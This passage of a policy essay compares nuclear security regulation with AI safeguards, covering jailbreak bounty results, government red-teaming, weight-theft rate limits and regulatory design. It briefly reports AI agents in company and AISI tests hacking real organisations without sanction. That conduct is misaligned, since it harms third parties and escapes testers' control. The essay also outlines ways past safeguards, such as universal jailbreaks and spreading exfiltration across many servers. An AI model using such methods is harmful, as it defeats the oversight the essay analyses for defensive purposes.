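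Another reason is that a company bears most of the expense of strong security and loses some research speed, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. If only one company strengthens its security, its rivals gain an advantage. A government could share the expense or, as nuclear regulators do, require every developer to meet the same level of security.

There are also good reasons for caution about government protection. A government that protects a model gains influence over it and may want to use that influence. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their models in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. Security clearances would probably shut out many foreign researchers, on whom AI companies rely heavily. Government protection can also fail. RAND's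 list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security includes several American intelligence agencies. A company that expects the government to protect it may also spend less on its own defences.

The experts RAND consulted ranged from those who thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that standard tools could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

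That judgement is a strong objection to promising perfect security for a model that serves millions of customers. It is a weaker objection for a model kept on an isolated network, as the level 5 designs propose. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 experts, adds that weights are unusually defensible because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. States also have limited resources. By RAND's definition, even the strongest run only a handful of top-priority operations, so a defence that only such an operation can defeat will protect most models most of the time. Delaying theft also has some value, because a stolen model loses much of its commercial and military worth as better ones appear, though it can still help with a weapon.

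Governments could start with the work only they can do, such as checking staff against intelligence files and warning companies about particular attackers. They could do both without running the data centres or owning the models. A company whose safeguards aren't designed to stop state attackers could tell its government which models it can't protect from them, so that the government, which has the power to act, knows about the gap before a thief finds it.

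## How well can AI safeguards be tested against a stated adversary?

A company that has decided which attackers its safeguards should stop can pay people to act as those attackers. Some testers try to talk a model into giving dangerous help, and others try to break in and copy its weights. Companies publish much more about misuse tests than about theft tests, so most available figures concern hostile customers.

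### Paying people to get past the classifiers

Anthropic uses what it calls Constitutional Classifiers to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on examples generated from a written list of what its models may and may not discuss.

It tests the classifiers with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for getting past them. The biggest prizes are for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question. Someone building a weapon needs many answers, so a trick that works only once is much less dangerous.

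Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first bounty, on a prototype. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, describes a February 2025 public challenge in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Most of the later figures come from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper by Anthropic staff. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight test questions, it gets an answer that scores at least half as well as an unprotected model's. The attempt count for the newest classifiers in that paper comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives the figures for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

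| What people attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 people, over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, over 300,000 chats in a week | One universal jailbreak; four teams shared $55,000 |
| First-generation classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of which worked on every question |
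| Classifier that reads both sides of a conversation, on Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | Two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of which worked on every question |
| Cheaper two-stage version, on Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | Five high-risk vulnerabilities |
| Newest classifiers in the paper | 198,000 queries, over 1,700 hours | One high-risk vulnerability |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | About 100,000 attempts, about 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on particular tasks |

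The newest classifiers in the paper had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, about 0.005 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the first generation. However, that rate is based on only one success in 198,000 queries. At the two-stage version's rate, the same number of queries would produce 1.7 successes on average, and one or none almost half the time. There is stronger evidence that the three later designs as a group beat the first generation, with 8 successes in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000. Even that comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the questions and the prizes between tests.

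The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the newest classifiers also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues mean that no attack got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But a footnote in the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on more than five of the eight, so it seems to meet the footnote's definition.

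The classifiers may be better than the number of successful attacks suggests, for two reasons. First, attackers who get through may end up with a worse model. On a test of PhD-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32% under another. Second, the newest classifiers refuse only 0.05% of ordinary requests, down from 0.38%, so Anthropic did not make them stronger simply by refusing more of them.

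### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of those tests. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. However, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

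Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (its mock attackers), reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. That looks like a graded approach, with the strongest protection where the harm could be worst. Davies also found that more capable models were barely better at resisting attack, with differences in capability explaining only about 10% of the variation. Companies therefore have to build stronger safeguards deliberately as their models become more dangerous.

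More recent results are similar. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star. The testers pass their findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

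Government experts always succeed while bounty hunters mostly fail, partly because the experts are more skilled. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Government experts and bounty hunters represent different adversaries. A novice who wants to make a known weapon probably can't do what AISI's red team does, but may be able to copy or buy the work of someone who can. Relying only on a bounty would therefore make the safeguards look stronger than they are, and relying only on the expert result would exaggerate how easily most people could get past them.

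### What a clean record proves

If a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can reject, at the 95% confidence level, any value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a safeguard passes 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. After 20 trials without a failure, the bound is about 14%. An AI company can run 300 trials in an afternoon, while a nuclear power plant that faced two NRC-led mock attacks every three years would need 30 years to collect 20 results.

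It is hard to say what counts as one trial of an AI safeguard. The bounty on the newest classifiers involved 198,000 queries in about 1,700 hours, or nearly two a minute. Many were probably small variations on the same idea, and so not independent. A company wants to know whether a group of attackers would eventually get through, so the group's whole campaign is a better unit to count as one trial.

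The illustrative threat in the last section was three people working for three months, or about 1,560 hours if they worked full time (3 people × 13 weeks × 40 hours). The whole bounty therefore took about as much effort as one such campaign. If it counted as a single trial, a perfect record would be almost no evidence that the safeguards work, since the exact upper bound on the attackers' success rate for n = 1 is 95%. That is too pessimistic, because the participants presumably tried a variety of approaches, but the right bound is much closer to 95% than to 3/198,000.

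Twenty such campaigns would take about 31,000 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, they would cost about $3 million, which a leading AI company could afford.

Attackers also learn from failure, and Anthropic has tried to reproduce this in automated tests on simple hacking tasks. The attacker gets up to 400 turns and can go back and try something else whenever the safeguards block it. SC Media reports that these attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic added that the tasks were mostly simpler than real hacking, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks.

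Sharing among attackers is a bigger problem than learning. If 10,000 people each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If that person publishes the method, everybody else's chance rises from almost zero to almost 100% until the company blocks it. Nuclear attackers can learn from each other too, but a route through one plant's fence won't get anyone into a different plant.

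Testers should measure how quickly a company notices and blocks a jailbreak that is already in circulation. The company's red team could use one without telling the staff who monitor accounts, then time the staff's response. A fix for an AI safeguard can protect every customer at once, whereas each nuclear plant has to repair its own defenses.

### A classifier built with a nuclear agency

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. Anthropic built the classifier from that list. It tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts, because NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The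 classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

Its only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts that it missed. These misses made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test set (3.8 / 5.2) was concerning. If there were 400 prompts, only about 110 were harmless. With no false alarms in 110 trials, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is still almost 3%.

In real traffic, nearly all conversations about nuclear topics are presumably harmless. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, probably far more than the number of real weapons projects. Once Anthropic began using the classifier, it found false alarms, for example in conversations about events in the Middle East. A second program that reviewed several flagged conversations together recognised that they were harmless. Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore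 real ones, as the Y-12 break-in showed.

The 96% figure measures how well the classifier labels invented prompts, not how well it withstands an attacker who keeps changing their approach. Smaller but more relevant evidence comes from some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying requests without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. Such a surprise would be too dangerous in a mock attack on a nuclear site.

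### Turning hours of effort into an estimate of risk

AISI published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. It asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are good enough, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why this is sufficient. Stating the goal first matters because a developer that ran its tests first could choose a goal its results already met.

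In May 2025 AISI followed this with an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. The developer uses the estimate to model how many would-be attackers would give up and how much harm the rest could do. It keeps updating the estimate after release so that it can respond if the safeguards become easier to beat.

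As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose 100 people a year seriously try to build a weapon. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without an AI model's help and a 1 in 100 chance with it. If the model's safeguards take 200 hours to beat, 10 people persist long enough to get help, compared with 60 if the safeguards take 20 hours.

| Situation | People who get help | Expected successes a year |
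|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model without safeguards | 100 | 1.00 |
| Safeguards that take 200 hours to beat | 10 | 0.19 |
| Safeguards that take 20 hours to beat | 60 | 0.64 |
| Somebody publishes a working jailbreak, and everyone uses it | 100 | 1.00 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.90 expected successes a year. The 200-hour safeguards cut this by 90%, to 0.09. The percentage would be the same whether 10 or 1,000 people tried each year. As with conditional risk at a nuclear site, a developer can compare two safeguards without knowing how many attackers there are, but it needs that number to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

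The estimate of persistence is probably the least reliable part. Red-teamers can record how long a jailbreak took them, but nobody can test how long real terrorists would keep trying. Converting an expert's hours into a novice's is also guesswork, especially if the novice can buy a jailbreak. Still, this approach is better than reporting only that testers spent 1,700 hours, because the company must say what it thinks those hours mean, and critics can then dispute a particular number.

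### Timing a theft of the weights

Weight security fits the nuclear framework of detection, delay and response more closely. As the earlier two-terabyte theft example showed, a limit on the rate of outgoing data can give the security team time to act. Transferring one terabyte takes about 11.6 days at 1 MB per second, but only about 17 minutes at 1 GB per second.

Suppose an alarm goes off after 10 GB have left, and the security team needs two hours to assess it and cut the connection. With the transfer rate limited to 1 MB per second, the thief leaves with about 17 GB, or less than 2% of the weights. Even if the staff ignored the alarm for a four-day weekend, the thief would have only about a third of the weights.

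A company can test this cheaply, without making another copy of the weights, by trying to send out a file of random numbers of the same size. The testers would record when the alarm sounded, when somebody looked at it and when the transfer stopped. They should also check whether the limit applies to the company's whole network or to each server. If a thief could use 100 servers at 1 MB per second each, the 11.6 days would fall to less than three hours. Theft by an employee who carries out a disk would need a separate test.

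Companies report little about how well their limits on outgoing traffic work. Anthropic described the first version of its limits as preliminary. It does not appear to have published the rate it allows, how quickly its staff respond, or whether anyone has tried to get around the limits. Publishing the exact rate would help a thief plan, so keeping it secret is defensible, but an independent tester could check the figures and publish only whether the company would stop the theft in time.

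### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral did this under a programme in which Anthropic lets outside researchers test its systems and report what they find. The agents got in through software that other companies supply for tasks such as sales and HR, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

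Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, which held some business contact details and basic user account records but not customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

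The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, not disclosing everything it had done in the systems, and exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft report for the Post, thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

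Stamos's view seems right, but the intrusion is weak evidence about the security of model weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are supposed to keep criminal hackers and corporate spies away from the weights, and Cathedral did not reach the weights. A hostile intruder might have got further because it would not have stopped to write a report. Salary details and internal messages could also help a spy choose an employee to bribe or impersonate. A nuclear mock attack is a better kind of test because the attackers continue until they reach the target or the guards stop them.

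Cathedral sells AI security tools to government agencies and businesses, so it benefits if the failure looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor. At Y-12, the company being tested helped plan the exercise and had a financial stake in passing. Anthropic had less control over Cathedral, but it wrote the rules, and there was apparently no neutral referee to settle what the agents had done.

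Such programmes could help remedy this by requiring a complete log of the testers' activity and giving a copy to an independent body. This would protect honest testers as well as the company. The rules also need to specify when a tester must stop and ask permission, particularly when the route goes through a supplier that may not have agreed to a test.

AI agents make these rules more important, because the testers may lose control of them. Chowdhary notes that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models hacked real organisations during the company's tests. AISI reported that agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it then tightened the security of its tests. Nuclear exercises reduce a similar danger by using blanks and referees who can stop the action. An AI test needs an equivalent,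 such as a network that the agents can't leave.

It is also unclear who has the right to test AI safeguards. The NRC can inspect an American power plant whether or not the owner agrees. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and bug bounty hunters rely on a company's invitation. A company that expected to do badly could invite nobody, or exclude the systems it was most worried about.

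### Plenty of tests, but no pass mark

AI companies can run far more tests than nuclear operators can. The NRC completed 33 mock attacks in 2025, while bounty hunters made about 100,000 attempts on Claude Fable 5 alone. Bounty hunters also attack the real safeguards, whereas mock attackers at a nuclear site have to simulate some actions, such as blowing open a door. If bounty hunters find a jailbreak, the company can fix the problem and try the same attack again the next day.

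Test results for AI safeguards go out of date quickly. A power plant's walls and guard posts stay much the same for years, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 less than three months later. A new model may respond differently to an old jailbreak, and a company may also adjust its classifiers between releases. Earlier results still help show which defences work, but each new version needs its own tests.

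Tests of AI safeguards also have no agreed pass mark. At American nuclear power plants, mock attackers have traditionally won if they destroyed a defined set of equipment. An AI company can choose how many questions a jailbreak must work on, and how detailed the answers must be, to count as a success. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that, according to Anthropic, some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. That may well be true, but Anthropic was judging its own product.

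Anthropic has acknowledged the lack of a common standard, and it published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks when it made Fable 5 available again after a break. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale covers cybersecurity, runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and accounts for how much ability an attacker gains and how broad the gain is. A shared scale would make jailbreaks easier to compare, but it would not determine how much effort a safeguard should withstand before a company releases a model.

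If the stated adversary is three people with three months and $20,000, a regulator or company could give 20 separate teams those resources and require that none get through the safeguards. Even if none did, the chance of such a team succeeding could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Someone would have to decide whether that was low enough for a model that could help make a biological weapon.

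## Should AI frameworks prescribe safeguards or require results?

A performance-based rule might require a model's safeguards to withstand attacks by 20 teams for three months each. A prescriptive rule might require every developer to limit the data leaving the servers that hold its model's weights. AI companies have made commitments of both kinds. They have also promised to publish information, and some of their promises are too loose to fit any of these three categories.

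### What the companies have promised

| Commitment | Type | What an outside reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits the data that can leave its network, as part of ASL-3 | Named measure | What the limit is, who can change it and whether it works |
| Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level for models with a given ability | Result | Whether attackers of that class could copy the weights |
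| Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" should be very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Result | Whether a test team gets through, although the policy leaves "realistic" undefined |
| Anthropic publishes regular risk reports | Disclosure | Whether each report appears and covers the promised subjects |
| A company "may consider" pausing development | None of these | Very little |

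The limit on outgoing data is the clearest example of a named measure. A reviewer with access to the network could read the setting, look up who has changed it and try to send out a large dummy file. The check might take a few days, and two reviewers would probably reach the same conclusion.

Google DeepMind's commitment is the clearest example of requiring a result, because it adopts the goals of RAND's security levels but not their lists of benchmark measures. For a model that could automate AI research, the goal is to stop most operations by leading intelligence agencies. No reviewer could reproduce such operations, so a reviewer would have to run smaller tests and infer from them how well the safeguards would work against a much stronger attacker.

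Many commitments are vaguer than either example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria, adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies often used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, and promised to develop safeguards without specifying them. The scores cover only written policies, so they may be unfair to a company with good security and a short policy, though outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written.

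### The case for a list

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles for regulating advanced AI. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce.

Prescribed safeguards most benefit small developers and new regulators. A start-up can buy multifactor login and an outside security review, but it probably can't pay ten professionals to attack its systems for months. An inspector with ordinary computer security training can check the login and the review. A regulator could also adopt a list of safeguards quickly, since RAND published its benchmark measures in 2024.

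A list of required safeguards also makes it hard for a company to dispute whether it has complied. For example, a company either keeps its weights only on servers or it doesn't, and if it drops that measure, anyone reading the list can see the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their policies. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company had good reason to revise its policy or was backing away from its commitments.

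A regulator could draw its list of measures from commitments that companies have made. In the same study, a company that matched the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The industry could hardly call these measures impractical, since at least one company has already promised each of them.

### How a list goes wrong

Schuett and colleagues give two main objections to specific rules: they go out of date, and they encourage box-ticking.

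A rule that prescribes a particular safeguard could quickly become outdated. Judging by Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a law requiring the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers would have mandated an inferior safeguard within about a year. The IAEA avoids this problem by accepting equivalent alternatives to most of the measures it recommends. That works well for a company with a better idea, but somebody then has to judge whether the alternative is equivalent, which means assessing its performance.

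A company could pass a checklist inspection and still be vulnerable to theft, even if every item on the list is a good safeguard. It could limit outgoing data and install alarms but have nobody on duty at weekends to respond. It could also limit each server's outgoing data separately and miss a thief who uses a hundred servers.

Prescribing a list of safeguards also makes the regulator responsible if they prove too weak, as in nuclear security. That seems acceptable for a small model but harder to justify for one that could help make a biological weapon, because the developer knows far more than the regulator about how the model might fail.

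### The case for requiring results

Requiring a result lets developers with different businesses protect their models differently. A company that uses a model only for its own research could keep it on an isolated network. A company with millions of customers would need other methods, and a single list of safeguards would suit one of them badly. If someone invents a better classifier, developers can adopt it without waiting for a new rule.

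Testing for a result can also find gaps between measures. A tester posing as a thief and using a hundred servers at once would expose the mistake that the checklist missed.

The objections to requiring results are mostly practical. No government has described the attackers an AI company must stop, and there is no agreed pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

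A pass mark can let bad safeguards through or reject good ones. Suppose a regulator sends 20 teams and requires that none get through. Safeguards that each team would beat 14% of the time would pass by luck about 5% of the time, while good safeguards that each team would beat only 1% of the time would fail about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). The company should therefore get another chance. But if it can retake the test without changing anything, the bad safeguards have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The regulator would need to know about every attempt and require a real change between them, which it can't do if the company runs its own tests and reports only the best one.

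Testers are scarce too. If five leading developers each released four highly dangerous models a year, and each model faced 20 campaigns of 1,560 hours, the work would require about 310 full-time testers. At $100 an hour, it would cost about $62 million a year, which those companies could afford. Finding that many qualified people outside the companies would be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues that a proposed requirement for government assessment before release would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

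### Are principles the same as results?

A principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", is broader than a performance-based requirement. A nuclear operator required to defeat the design basis threat knows which attackers to plan for, while a developer told to be secure must decide that itself. An argument for principles therefore does not necessarily support requiring results.

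Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, but with some requirements written as rules from the beginning. Their recommendation is conditional on regulators and third parties closely monitoring how developers comply, and on governments urgently building up their regulators' expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

Their advice depends on seven assumptions, and they accept that a reader who rejects these might prefer more rules:

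- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

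These assumptions still fit misuse safeguards quite well. Safeguard designs change with each generation of models, and AISI's testers have repeatedly found faults in safeguards that only the companies could have built. The assumptions fit the security of model weights less well, because much of it is ordinary computer security, for which good practices already exist. The last assumption is reasonable for a company with billions of dollars in revenue and doubtful for a small one.

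Regulators could therefore write specific rules for basic weight security now, and require results from safeguards against customer misuse of the most capable models. This fits the view of Schuett and colleagues that the right level of detail can vary from one requirement to another.

The advice also fails without close oversight, because a company that interprets a broad principle with nobody checking is in much the same position as one with a voluntary policy.

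### A combined scheme

Many states prescribe measures for less dangerous nuclear material and require results for the most dangerous, Category I. A similar AI scheme might prescribe baseline measures for every frontier model and, for the top tier, require safeguards that can stop a stated adversary, as checked by independent tests. The top tier could begin where a model can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

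| Party | Every frontier model | Top tier, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Gives the authority its powers and budget | Describes the attackers, reviews the description regularly and takes responsibility for stronger ones |
| Independent authority | Writes the baseline list, inspects and updates the list | Sets the pass mark, chooses the testers, and approves or rejects the developer's case |
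| Developer | Installs the measures and reports incidents | Designs safeguards against the stated attackers and shows that they work |
| Testers | Check samples of the baseline measures | Act as the stated attackers and report to the authority and the developer at the same time |

The baseline might include keeping weights only on servers, limiting outgoing data across the whole network, recording who opens the weight files and having someone on duty to respond to alarms. These measures would still apply in the top tier, so a developer with a flawed design would not fall below the minimum.

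Rules on vetting and secrecy would be fixed for every tier, as they are in some states' nuclear schemes. The developer might have to check the identity and record of anyone with access to the model weights, and require two people to approve any copy. Testers and officials would have to keep the exact attacker numbers on computers with no network connection, and could not work for a rival developer for a set period.

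Suppose a company's new model reaches the top tier. The government gives the company a description like the illustrative one above. The company designs its safeguards and applies for approval. The authority sends 20 teams, and two get through with the same jailbreak. The company changes its classifier, and the authority sends new teams. If the new teams fail, the authority approves the model until the company significantly changes the model or its safeguards.

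The obvious objection is delay, since a company may have its next model ready before a three-month test is over. A team of 12 could do the same 1,560 hours of work in a little over three weeks, although it would have less time to learn from its failures. The authority could also allow an early release to vetted organisations and, when a new model used the same safeguards, test only what had changed. A delay of a few weeks seems reasonable for the most dangerous models, but it would hurt each company less if its rivals faced it as well.

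### Safety cases as applications for approval

The developer's application could be a safety case, structured similarly to the claims, arguments and evidence that British nuclear operators submit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes three arguments that AI safety cases typically use. A developer can argue that a model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

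The first argument is easiest to make for a weak model and stops being available as models improve, as Anthropic has found with its threshold for AI research. The third argument does not hold after a theft, because the thief can retrain the model. A top-tier developer would therefore rely mostly on its safeguards, and the results of the 20 campaigns would be its main evidence.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer can't explain why the hours its red team spent reflect the effort a real attacker would make, the authority can refuse approval without having to prove that the model is dangerous. The case should also state what would make it invalid, such as a jailbreak that spreads online, so that the developer must reapply if that happens.

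A safety case that a company writes and approves itself is still useful, because writing down an argument tends to expose its weak steps. But it is not regulation, because no one outside the company can reject it.

### The missing party

In nuclear security, the state defines the attackers an operator must guard against, and an independent authority approves the operator's security plan. An AI company often does both, so Anthropic did not need outside approval to narrow the range of insiders that ASL-3 covers.

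The companies' internal checks are also weak. Seven of the 12 companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

Several American politicians and campaign groups want to fill this gap. In her office's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders asking that government, not companies, set binding standards and that independent audits be mandatory.

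The White House has taken a smaller step. Its task force on advanced AI gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Unless someone else sets the standard, an auditor can only check whether a company does what it promised.

People disagree about who should do the checking. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but a competitive market of verifiers can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues, in effect, that no such market exists yet. It proposes that the government do the work first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms, while keeping the power to act. The Institute for Security and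 Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments might be faster and more independent.

The government seems the better tester to start with. A verifier with five possible clients would lose a fifth of its market by offending one of them, and Y-12 is an example of the risk when a contractor has a financial stake in the result. If private firms do the testing, the authority should choose and pay them, perhaps from fees it charges all developers.

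NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to an earlier federal proposal because audits could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern is fair, since each person with access to a company's systems is another possible leak. It justifies strict secrecy rules and a small number of testers, but it is a weak reason to have no testers, because nuclear inspectors see secrets that would be far more useful to a terrorist.

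The authority also has to be independent of the government's interest in a successful AI industry. Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The current American AI bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote business.

### What the laws require

None of the three American bills below had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

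| Law or bill | What it mainly asks of developers | Type | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A framework that meets set criteria, including security against named kinds of attacker | Mixture of measures and results | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, transparency reports and incident reports | Disclosure, plus a duty to keep their own promises | State officials |
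| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Mostly disclosure | State officials |
| FRONTIER Act | A framework with minimum contents and a yearly audit | Disclosure, with a loose required result for the largest companies | Private verifiers licensed by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a model's release | Licence | Private verifiers and a federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models that meet government safety standards | Measures or results, depending on the standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

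The EU code comes closest to the IAEA's mixture of prescribed measures and required results. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code also lists security measures, but a company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. The main difference from the nuclear scheme is that the company itself describes the attackers. The AI Office could reduce this difference by publishing a minimum description.

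California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that lawmakers may entrench bad policy if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own practices and publish the evidence, while officials verify the companies' claims. The evidence should then help lawmakers write better rules.

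Starting with disclosure was sensible, and the incident reports could help a government describe the attackers. Companies have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. But *Trust but Verify* says that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, which weakens the case for stopping at disclosure.

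SB 53 can also discourage clear promises. A company faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can plainly break a promise to keep outgoing data under a specific limit, but probably not a promise of "appropriate" security. Requiring frameworks to include certain minimum content would reduce the advantage of being vague.

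New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach as California's SB 53. When RAISE was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped the two because both would make major developers publish their safety and security protocols. *Trust but Verify* lists New York and Illinois among the states that have followed California's example.

The FRONTIER Act would go further, but it would leave most of the judgement to companies and private verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office, the version introduced in July would have the regulator set minimum contents for frameworks and would require large developers to follow their own frameworks and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are good enough. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive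 of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

In the July version, the verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test does require a result, but an odd one for security. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, so the model passes easily. An extra $50 million of safeguards might cut the chance to 0.2%, saving $1.8 billion a year on average, yet the test would not require them. It would also allow more useful models to be more dangerous. Nuclear states may weigh a plant's benefits when they set the design basis threat, but a plant can't remove guards because it sells more electricity.

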